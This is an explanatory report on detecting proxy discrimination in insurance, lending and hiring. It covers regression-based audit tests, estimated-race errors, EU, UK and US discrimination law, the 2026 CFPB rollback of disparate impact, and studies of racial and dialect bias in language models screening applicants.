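Huang and Hooker describe a 2023 draft from the Colorado Division of Insurance that takes this approach to life insurance. The insurer would regress approvals or premiums on traditional underwriting factors, newer variables and race, then repeat the regression without race. Any newer variable whose coefficient changed might be contributing to unfair discrimination. The US Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to investigate whether credit-based insurance scores were proxies for race.

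A January 2024 proposal from the New York State Department of Financial Services would have insurers identify variables that cause differences in outcomes for protected groups and show that their variables do not act as unlawful proxies. Huang and Hooker think comparing coefficients could meet this requirement. They worked from the two proposals, so the final rules may differ.

Whether the regression predicts claims or prices matters a great deal. The table shows the test's result for the invented insurer if the auditor knew every customer's group and postcode.

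| Outcome in the regression | Southern coefficient without group | Southern coefficient with group | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Postcode-only price | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Discrimination-free price | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Price using group and postcode | 80 | 20 | 60 |

When claims are the outcome, the shift of 60 equals the part of the unaware insurer's Southern surcharge that comes from using postcode as a proxy. When the postcode-only price is the outcome, adding group membership to the regression causes no shift, because postcode already explains that price perfectly. The isolated test fails for much the same reason. There is a shift in the price regression when the insurer charges by group directly, although postcode isn't acting as a proxy in that case.

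The Colorado draft uses premiums as an outcome, so an audit that follows it could clear an insurer like this one. Real audits rarely include every variable in the pricing formula. A shift can appear when some are missing, but it may reflect the omitted variables. A regression with claims as the outcome is better for finding proxies, and the auditor can then check whether the insurer's surcharge is closer to 80 or 20.

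### Conditional demographic parity

The Colorado draft also included a test of whether groups pay different prices after the auditor accounts for approved risk factors. Huang and Hooker call the underlying standard conditional demographic parity. In its usual form, it requires

E[*P* | *X*, *A* = *a*] = E[*P* | *X*, *A* = *b*],

where *P* is the price, *X* the approved factors and *A* the protected attribute. In other words, members of different groups with the same approved factors should pay the same on average.

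Whether a price passes the test depends on which factors the regulator approves. If postcode is approved, the invented insurer's postcode-only price passes, because everyone in a postcode pays the same. If no factors are approved, the test compares overall averages and finds the gap of 48. Neither result separates the 36 due to proxy discrimination from the 12 due to living in the South.

Under the draft, an insurer would pass if the regression found no statistically significant racial difference. It would also pass if any significant difference was below 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% of the average premium. Huang and Hooker object that an insurer with little data could pass because the test was too weak to detect a large gap. They suggest equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation, in which the insurer passes only if the data show that the gap is within the tolerance. The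 auditor can also conclude that there isn't enough information.

### Testing 34 Illinois insurers

Huang and Hooker ran both tests on the Illinois car insurance quotes, which covered 923 zip codes. In 104 of these, at least half the residents were not white. Their regressions included average local losses, and the parity test also controlled for whether the zip code was in Chicago.

The test for conditional parity required a gap of at most 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 insurers failed. After the adjustments, premiums in minority zip codes were between 9% and 43% higher. The choice of tolerance made a big difference because, by the paper's figures, 17 of the insurers met the ratio requirement and failed only on the dollar limit.

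For the proxy test, Huang and Hooker checked whether the coefficient on local losses shifted when they added an indicator for minority zip codes. They flagged an insurer if the shift was statistically significant and exceeded 10% of the original coefficient. The number flagged depended on how they calculated the margin of error:

| Calculation | Significant shifts | Significant and above 10% |
|---|---|---|
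| Treats the two regressions as independent | 0 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Allows for their shared data | 34 of 34 | 16 of 34 |

The two regressions use the same quotes, so a different sample of zip codes would tend to move both coefficients in the same direction. This makes the difference between them much more stable than either coefficient. Accounting for this correlation reduced the standard error of the difference by 92% on average. At Farmers Automobile, the coefficient shifted by 22.2%, the largest shift among the flagged insurers. That shift was about one standard error from zero when the coefficients were treated as independent, and over twelve when their correlation was included.

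An insurer's formula gives the same quote every time for the same driver and address, so the usual standard errors also wrongly treat the part of a price that the regression doesn't explain as random. That part is left over because the formula is more complicated than the audit model. In the parity test, correcting for this raised or lowered the standard error by more than 15% for 14 insurers, but the gaps were so large that no verdict changed.

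The parity results are easier to interpret than the proxy results. They show that quotes were higher in minority areas than two broad controls could explain. The shift in the coefficient on local losses adds little to this finding. By the omitted-variable formula, the shift equals the remaining price gap multiplied by the coefficient on local losses in a regression predicting which areas are minority areas. A remaining gap therefore produces a shift whenever local losses help predict which areas are minority areas, and there is no shift without a gap. Both the gap and the shift could arise because an insurer used a legitimate local factor that the audit left out.

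The researchers also chose the 10% threshold themselves. Geico Indemnity, with a shift of 10.2%, was flagged, while Metropolitan Group, with a shift of 9.3%, was not. The average local losses came from 2012 to 2014, but the quotes were from 2017. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of their method, not as a judgment of any one insurer.

### When the auditor has to estimate race

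Many auditors don't know customers' race, so they estimate it from names and addresses. The Colorado draft recommended this when insurers lacked the data. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* shows that even fairly accurate estimates can make a racial gap look much smaller or larger than it is.

Errors mix the groups together. If some white people receive the label "Black", their prices enter the average for Black customers. Suppose that *n*(*k*, *j*) people who really belong to group *k* receive the label *j*, and that β(*k*) is the true average for group *k*. Then, if the errors are otherwise unrelated to price, the expected average for everyone labelled *j* is

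the sum over all groups *k* of *n*(*k*, *j*) × β(*k*) ÷ the total number labelled *j*.

This usually pulls the groups' averages towards each other, with the largest group having the most influence. But errors based on addresses may be related to price, and then the estimated gap can grow. The invented insurer's postcode-only price, with its true gap of 48, shows both possibilities:

| How the auditor assigns groups | People labelled correctly | Estimated gap |
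|---|---|---|
| True group | 100% | 48 |
| True group, with one in five labels switched at random | 80% | 29 |
| Every Southerner in B, every Northerner in A | 80% | 80 |

The two flawed methods are equally accurate, but one underestimates the gap by 40% and the other overestimates it by 67%. The postcode method labels people as B if and only if they pay the higher price.

Errors in group labels can also hide a proxy in a coefficient-shift test. Switching one in five labels at random, as in the earlier example of a third party with noisy records, would leave the postcode coefficient at 64 instead of 20, so the test would find a shift of 16 instead of 60. If the auditor assigned groups by postcode alone, the regression couldn't distinguish group from postcode.

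The researchers tested this on about 1.85 million registered voters in North Carolina who had reported their race. They matched each voter to the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age, gender and zip code. They estimated each voter's race from first name, surname and address, and used the most likely group as the label. About 74% of the people labelled Black had reported being Black, and 86% of those labelled white had reported being white.

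The next table shows how much more each group paid than white voters, in dollars a month. The middle column isolates the mixing effect by giving every voter the average premium of their true group and then comparing the estimated groups.

| Group | Reported race | Mixing effect alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
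| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Mixing alone would have reduced the gap between Black and white voters by about a third, partly because 82,036 white voters received the label "Black" and 140,072 Black voters received the label "white", which raised the average for the "white" label. But the measured gap was 29% larger with estimated race than with reported race. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, and local income, poverty and unemployment, it was 31% larger, at $2.27 instead of $1.74. For the other groups, the adjusted estimates were within about 5% of those based on reported race.

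The likely explanation is that address affects both the premium and the estimate of race. The method tends to assign people to the most common group where they live, so it is more likely to mislabel Black people in mostly white areas as white and white people in mostly Black areas as Black. Across the 100 zip codes, these errors were still related to premiums after the researchers accounted for each area's racial mix and economic conditions.

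The link between errors and prices is probably stronger in this dataset than in many audits. The researchers used a standard driver with a clean record and good credit, so premiums varied only with age, gender and zip code. Real prices also depend on a customer's own driving and credit history. This extra variation might weaken the upward distortion and leave mixing as the larger problem. That would fit the small-business loan study, where errors in estimated race made gaps look smaller.

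An auditor can't correct for this with a single adjustment, because the direction of the error depends on how prices vary with location. If some customers have reported their race, the auditor can run the regression both ways on that group and see how far the results differ. Without such data, some researchers calculate a range of gaps, rather than a single figure, that is consistent with what is known. A trusted third party that holds customers' reported race could also run the audit.

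## Cases in lending, insurance and public benefits, and the law applied to them

If an auditor finds a gap between groups, that alone does not prove that anyone broke the law. A court will also ask why the organisation used the covariates behind the gap and whether it could have managed without them. In some countries, it will also ask how closely a covariate matches the protected attribute, because a very close match can make the discrimination direct rather than indirect.

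### Loan applications in Southern Europe

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) trained several models without sensitive attributes on 20,000 anonymised applications to an online lender in Southern Europe. About 15% of the loans defaulted within a year. Alcarva then compared a disadvantaged group, defined by ethnicity and social position together, with the other applicants. The approval ratio is the group's approval rate divided by everyone else's.

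| Model | Accuracy (AUC) | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model trained with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

If a lender approved 60% of other applicants, a ratio of 0.67 would mean it approved about 40% of the disadvantaged group, and a ratio of 0.58 would mean it approved about 35%. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, any ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

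The isolated test would give zero for the first two models because neither takes a sensitive attribute as input, so it could not show that one has a wider gap than the other.

The neural network was more accurate than the logistic regression and also had the wider gap. This would be expected if a more flexible model absorbs more of the missing attribute's effect, but the network may also have found more real differences in risk, and the approval ratio cannot separate these explanations. Alcarva also reports that, among applicants who would repay, the logistic regression approved the disadvantaged group at a rate 16.5 percentage points lower. That difference isn't proof of proxy discrimination either, because if a group has more applicants near the cut-off, more of its good borrowers will fall just below it.

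Alcarva built these models for the study, so the ratios don't show how the lender treated anyone. A lender that used such a model would probably defend it by saying that its covariates predict default.

Alcarva's attempts to narrow the gap make that reply less convincing. Reweighing gives some training examples more weight so that group membership and repayment are no longer related in the training data. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. The resulting model was more accurate than the plain logistic regression and came much closer to equal approval rates.

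A lender using the logistic regression would therefore have had an alternative that was better on both measures, which could matter a great deal in court. The lender could still argue that logistic regression is easier to explain to applicants. Another problem is that a model trained to equalise outcomes without taking group membership as an input may do so by rewarding irrelevant proxies, as Lipton and colleagues found with long hair.

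### Free swimming and jobs for veterans

Simple rules can raise the same problem as statistical models. In *James v Eastleigh*, a British case described by Weerts and colleagues, a public swimming pool gave free entry to anyone who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men.

The council let people who had reached pension age swim free. Women reached pension age earlier than men, so a woman of 61 could swim free while a man of 61 had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners and had no wish to harm men, but the court held that this was direct sex discrimination. If a computer at the entrance set the price using only whether the visitor had reached pension age, a tester who switched the visitor's recorded sex and left that input alone would never see the price change.

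The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result in 1979 in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a case that Hellman discusses. Massachusetts gave military veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. Veteran status would count as a proxy for being male even under the stricter version of Sharma's test. Changing only an applicant's sex would again not have changed the hiring decision.

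The Court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination under the Constitution only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" that effect. The Court upheld the preference because Massachusetts had adopted it to reward veterans.

*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes a program that an employee of a British medical school wrote in the 1980s to sort applications. The employee adjusted the program until it matched the selectors' past decisions, which meant deducting points for being female and for being "non-Caucasian". The Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated illegally. Because the program used protected attributes directly, changing only the sex on a few applications would have quickly revealed the problem. A modern model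 trained on the same decisions, with sex and race removed, could reproduce much of the bias through other covariates and pass the same test.

### What each side has to prove

Indirect discrimination claims follow a similar order in Europe and the United States, but the two systems differ on who must address possible alternatives to the challenged practice.

| Stage | EU and UK | US employment law |
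|---|---|---|
| The rule | The claimant identifies a provision, criterion or practice that applies to everyone | The claimant identifies a particular employment practice |
| The disadvantage | It puts people with the protected attribute at a particular disadvantage | It has a disparate impact on them, usually shown with statistics |
| The justification | The defendant shows that it is an appropriate and necessary way (in UK terms, a proportionate way) to achieve a legitimate aim | The employer shows that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity |
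| Alternatives | A less harmful way to achieve the aim undermines the defendant's justification | The claimant can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt |

In the UK, the claimant must usually suffer the disadvantage personally as well.

Suppose a member of group B challenges the invented insurer's postcode-only prices. The rule being challenged is the price list, and the disadvantage is easy to show because 80% of group B pay the higher price of 200, compared with only 20% of group A.

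The insurer would reply that it needs to match premiums to claims, and that Southerners cost 80 more on average. The claimant would answer that living in the South adds only 20, and that the other 60 reflects who lives there. The claimant could also point to the discrimination-free prices of 150 and 170 as an alternative, since they bring in the same total and cut the group gap from 48 to 12.

However, the discrimination-free prices are less accurate. They differ from every customer's expected claims by 50, while the postcode-only prices differ by 32 on average. The insurer could also argue that it would lose its Northern customers, who would now be paying 150, to a rival still charging 120 there. A court would have to decide whether these reasons justify the larger gap, which no fairness measure can determine.

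The real dispute over car insurance in Illinois has the same form. The industry offered a justification when it objected that average local losses are a poor substitute for each company's own risk estimates. A court would need those estimates to test that justification.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if the customer's apartment number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. An online shop might similarly charge users of a certain web browser more because they are less attentive to prices. Apartment numbers and browsers aren't protected attributes. If they don't correlate with any protected attribute either, the people who pay more may have no discrimination claim, so the company may not have to justify the charge under discrimination law, however arbitrary it seems.

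### When a close proxy counts as direct discrimination

In EU and UK law, a defendant generally cannot justify direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats*, for example, the EU's highest court ruled against the use of sex in setting insurance premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims. If a court treated a proxy as equivalent to the protected attribute, arguments about accuracy or cost would no longer help the company that used it.

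Weerts and colleagues argue that this can happen with algorithms, and they propose two conditions. The proxy must be "inextricably linked" to the protected attribute, and it must have significantly influenced the worse treatment, though not necessarily as the main cause. Pregnancy is the standard example of such a link. The EU's highest court held in *Dekker* that a decision based on pregnancy is a decision based on sex.

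British courts look for an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the rule disadvantages must have the protected attribute, although the rule need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The swimming pool's rule met this test because it disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64. The invented insurer's prices would not meet it, because ten of the 50 customers in the South belong to group A and pay the higher price too. A preference for veterans like the one in Massachusetts would also fail it, because it disadvantages every man who never served. Claimants in the last two cases would have to argue indirect discrimination instead.

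The EU court has sometimes accepted a looser match. *WABE* concerned employers that banned visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief. A ban on all such signs was not direct discrimination, since anyone may hold a belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. That ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge, so its match with religion was not exact.

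A court may not accept a feature as a proxy for a protected one, even when the statistical link is strong. In *Jyske Finans*, a case about a Danish lender, the EU court held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues apply this to the Adult data, where everyone born in Laos is recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. They think a court would probably reject the link, partly because the data include only 23 such people. It would also be hard to argue that they would have been born elsewhere but for their race. A court would almost certainly accept the link between sex and the categories "husband" and "wife", since a husband would be in the other category but for his sex.

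Courts often use this "but for" question to decide whether treatment was on the ground of a protected attribute, but it isn't always decisive. In the UK case *B v A*, a manager dismissed a female employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed her if she had not been a woman. Her claim failed because he dismissed her over the end of the relationship, and her sex was only part of the background. So even if a causal counterfactual shows that Clara would have published more papers as a man, it does not establish that the university refused her tenure on the ground of her sex.

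Machine learning also creates proxies that combine several covariates, and it is unclear how complicated a combination courts will accept as a proxy. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine that 90% of the people who drive one model of car, live in one postal area and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. A company that wanted to exclude dark-skinned people could hide its purpose by excluding this group. A British claim based on exact correspondence would fail because the other 10% do not have dark skin. But a claimant can also prove direct discrimination from the decision-maker's reasons, so an email explaining why the company chose the group might be enough.

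In the UK and the EU, a model can therefore pass a test that changes only the protected feature and still discriminate directly. To detect this in the swimming pool case, a tester would have had to change whether the visitor had reached pension age and then check who was affected by that change.

### Reasons and causes

Hellman's analysis helps explain why the swimming pool and veterans cases came out differently. To discriminate is roughly to treat someone worse "because" they have a certain feature, and people understand "because" in two ways. On the reasons view, it refers to what the decision-maker consciously took as a reason. On the causes view, it refers to whatever caused the treatment.

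Hellman imagines an employer, Jack, choosing between Jane, who is white, and Jamal, who is Black. Jack sincerely believes that race is irrelevant, but he unconsciously sees Jamal as less qualified because of his race and hires Jane. Jack has discriminated by race on the causes view but not on the reasons view.

A machine learning model doesn't have reasons in this sense. On the reasons view, it therefore uses a proxy for race only if a person deliberately set it up to do so. A bank whose model excludes Black and Latino borrowers by zip code, without anyone intending it, would not be committing proxy discrimination. The Supreme Court's approach to the veterans' preference fits this view.

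The causes view allows for unintended proxies, but it doesn't specify what kind of connection makes something a proxy. On the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson's account, a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. This account works well for zip codes in segregated cities, but less well for the Facebook group for people with a genetic disease, because patients would probably seek each other's support even if nobody had ever discriminated against them.

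Hellman thinks the only way to choose between such accounts is to ask why the law protects certain attributes. Hellman's answer is that treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than doing so by the first letter of their surname. On this account, a feature is a proxy if it helps cause the different treatment and using it carries a similar message. Deliberately choosing a feature to pick out a group is not enough to make it a proxy. Using a proxy can be legal, but it needs as strong a justification as using the protected attribute itself.

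Hellman's account is easier to apply to a degree from a women's college than to a model with hundreds of covariates. A combination of car model, postal area and year of birth doesn't convey a message to anyone, even if it predicts skin colour correctly nine times out of ten. Under that account, the combination would seem not to be a proxy, and people harmed by its use would have to rely on the law of indirect discrimination.

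### The retreat from disparate impact in the United States

The US government has been abandoning disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

One of the clearest legal changes has been in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other attributes, and Regulation B sets out how they must comply. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, which opposes the change, Regulation B had recognised disparate-impact claims since 1977 under the name "effects test". The official commentary gave the example of a minimum income requirement for an overdraft, which might exclude more women and minority applicants. A lender could probably keep the requirement if it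 showed that income was related to creditworthiness.

The CFPB removed the effects test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), effective July 21, 2026. It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the about 64,500 comments it received were opposed. Lenders still may not use neutral criteria as proxies if they are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected attribute. But the regulation no longer covers a proxy that a model finds without anyone intending it.

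The bureau had already told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

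### The arguments for and against the lending rule

The CFPB's main argument is based on the wording of the credit law. In a 2015 case about the Fair Housing Act, the Supreme Court said that a statute covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits the statute's purpose. The Fair Housing Act has such text, because it makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit law only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" protected attributes, which the CFPB reads as referring to intent.

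Opponents reply that the Supreme Court itself used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate-impact claims in employment. They also cite a 1976 Senate report on the credit law, which named *Griggs* as a guide and said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB answers that a committee report cannot add what the statute leaves out.

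The CFPB's hardest task is to explain why the 2015 decision also allowed disparate-impact claims under the housing law's section on real-estate loans. That section is worded much like the credit law and also has no language about effects. The CFPB points to the section's exemption for property appraisers who consider factors other than race. It reasons that this exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal, so Congress must have assumed that the section covered unintentional discrimination too. The CFPB finds no similar clue in the credit law.

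Opponents of the CFPB's position point to the credit law's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. This suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that the provision could refer to different degrees of intention, such as acting on purpose or acting recklessly. That reading is possible but not the most obvious one.

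The administration also has practical reasons. The CFPB worries that lenders will consider race when designing their policies, simply to avoid being sued over unequal results, and thinks they may drop new products that would expand credit overall. The FTC has similarly argued that disparate-impact cases effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. Opponents told the CFPB that its proposal gave no examples of lenders doing this, and that intent is often impossible to prove, particularly when an automated model makes the decision.

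The intention test can also count against lenders that try to help a disadvantaged group, because it covers "advantaging" as well as "disadvantaging". Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum from Attorney General Pam Bondi that uses nearly the same words. The memorandum's examples of possible proxies include "lived experience" and geographic targeting. The new lending rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

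### Where the law stands in December 2026

An executive order can change what federal agencies enforce, but it cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. People can still bring their own disparate-impact claims where a statute allows it.

| Area | Disparate-impact claims under federal law |
|---|---|
| Employment | Available under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 |
| Age discrimination at work | Available since a 2005 Supreme Court decision |
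| Housing, including mortgages | Available under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court held in 2015 |
| Other credit, such as car loans | Rejected by the CFPB's rule; the Supreme Court has never decided |

The law in the last row is the least settled. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) allows disparate-impact claims, and two more have assumed so without deciding. It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's new interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. But ECOA protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

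On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the change, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The plaintiffs argue that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in new forms as lenders adopt AI. This was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

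In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, Illinois and New York, replied to the administration in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They wrote that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable under federal and state law. In their view, looking at effects also helps to expose unconscious prejudice and well-disguised deliberate discrimination. They stressed that only unjustified effects are illegal, so a company with a good enough reason for its policy can keep it. The guidance does not create new obligations.

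### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose a US car lender used postcode in the same way as the invented insurer. The isolated test would give zero, which would show only that the lender doesn't use group membership directly. Under a law that covers disparate impact, the lender would still have to justify the gap of 48.

Under the CFPB's new rule, the lender doesn't have to justify the gap between groups. A federal examiner could therefore learn most of what they would ask about from a test that changes only the protected attribute. The easiest way for the lender to satisfy the examiner is to delete that attribute and leave the proxy effect in place.

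The remaining question is whether anyone chose postcode in order to disadvantage a group. The isolated test cannot answer this, because it also gives zero when a manager picked the postcode boundary to keep group B out. Investigators would need other evidence, such as emails or records of models the lender considered and rejected. Measurements of proxy discrimination could still be supporting evidence. One industry group that backed the rule accepted that some of the evidence used in disparate-impact cases may also help to prove intentional discrimination. But if courts follow the reasoning in the veterans case, showing that the lender knew about the effect and went ahead anyway won't be enough.

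A lender that tries to reduce the gap may now take on a new legal risk. Reweighing, for example, uses applicants' group membership during training to change how the model treats the groups. A regulator might consider this a criterion designed to advantage people by race, even if the lender sees it as correcting a bias. Some lenders may therefore prefer not to measure the gap.

Other companies will have to keep measuring disparate impact. Several commenters who supported the CFPB's rule asked for confirmation that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own results, because the Fair Housing Act and state laws still require them to consider disparate impact. Another commenter expected banks to keep their compliance programmes largely unchanged for the same reason. The testing rules that Colorado and New York have proposed for insurers also rest on state law. A lender with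 customers in one of the fourteen states may satisfy the CFPB by passing an isolated test and still be open to a claim by the state's attorney general.

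## Swapping names in tests of language models

A bank's scoring formula has a fixed list of inputs, and an auditor can check whether race is one of them. But a language model that screens job applicants reads a whole CV, in which a name, a hobby or the wording of a sentence could indicate race. Auditors usually test such a model by replacing a name common among white people with one common among Black people, keeping the rest of the CV or loan file the same, and comparing the model's answers.

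Swapping names in a text is an isolated perturbation. The method copies field experiments in which economists sent employers made-up CVs that differed only in the name.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 US job postings, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

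GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

These averages hide many individual differences. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average.

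Some other recent name-swap tests have found almost no difference between groups. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), the model Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of loan applications with typically white names and 27.13% of otherwise identical ones with typically Black names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing.

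### A name is a proxy too

These tests give the model a name instead of a person's race. Researchers choose the name because it is a strong proxy for race. For example, *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses first names from lists based on US voter registrations and mortgage data, and adds surnames with strong racial associations.

*Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions that names also carry information about religion, nationality and age. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked how a model interpreted the names in their own audit. It identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the social class it inferred followed the same pattern. They conclude that no audit based on names can fully separate race from class and familiarity. A difference in how a model treats two names could therefore be a reaction to class, and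 a finding of no difference could mean that a penalty for class offset a preference for the racial group.

Some auditors state the group instead of implying it with a name. *HALF* (2025) adds phrases such as "Arab female software engineer" to the start of CVs that contain no other explicit sign of gender or ethnicity. This makes the group clear, but few real applicants introduce themselves that way.

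### What the swap leaves in place

A CV can also reveal group membership through the applicant's college, address, clubs, career breaks or dialect. A name swap leaves all of these unchanged, so it can't detect their effects.

If a screening model deducts points for a career break, changing the name on a CV from Emma to James does not remove the deduction.

### Dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* how much a test based on stated race can miss. They gave 12 models, including versions of GPT-2 and GPT-4, prompts that did not mention race but contained tweets in African American English or Standard American English, and compared the models' predictions about the writers. One pair of tweets differed in details such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".

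When the researchers named African Americans explicitly, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with the group were all positive, such as "brilliant". The models' strongest associations with the dialect were all negative, such as "lazy".

The researchers also gave the models imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% for texts in African American English and 62.1% for texts in Standard American English. For defendants already found to have committed murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English texts and 22.8% of cases with Standard American English texts. Training with human feedback had improved the models' associations with African Americans but had no clear effect on their associations with the dialect. No real court decides cases this way,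 and these models are now old, but the results show that good answers about a named group don't guarantee good answers about its members.

Some of the tweets were translations of each other, which isolates the effect of dialect. Others were unrelated tweets by different people, which are closer to a dependence-aware test because people who speak different dialects also tend to write about different things. Hofmann and colleagues warn that using only translations could underestimate the harm to real speakers, although the two sets gave similar results overall.

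*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three newer models: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. They still rated the African American English versions worse on most traits, and the differences generally grew when the models rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger. An employer that uses a language model to rank applicants against each other may therefore get more biased results than one that uses it to score them separately.

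Naming the dialect often increased the side-by-side differences, whereas naming the group in the 2024 study produced more favourable answers. But some of the traits, such as "articulate", partly describe the writing itself, so a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean a model would reject the writer for a job.

### Colleges

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with a simple name swap and instructions not to discriminate, and found gaps in interview rates close to zero. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps reached 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written explanations never mentioned race or gender.

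Next, they took anonymised CVs and added only a line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges, even though the CVs had no names.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus. Morehouse is a men's college, so swapping it for Emory also changes what the CV reveals about sex. Their best evidence that race mattered comes from changing the models' internal activity. They used a separate set of examples to find the activity that distinguished Black from white people, and when they neutralised it, the gap between colleges shrank too. However, those examples signalled race through names, so the neutralised activity may also have carried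 information about class.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tried a similar approach with loans, replacing the applicant's stated race in simulated applications with a university, such as Brigham Young University. Mentioning the university activated the same layers of the model as mentioning race explicitly. But the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints runs Brigham Young, so the university's name is also a strong cue for religion.

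### Clubs, languages and hobbies

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested several cues together. They wrote 100 nameless CVs for jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and with either men or women. For example, a CV might mention Tamil and Bharatanatyam dance, or Mandarin and building computers.

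Across the 18 models, CVs with cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, while those with cues associated with Malay and Indian applicants did worse. In one-to-one comparisons with a version that had none of these details, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points in an average model. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably help.

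Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found a much smaller effect on decisions. They wrote 620 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney, with the same declared language in each, and varied only the section on activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but when the cues were subtle they were right between 9% and 69% of the time, depending on the model.

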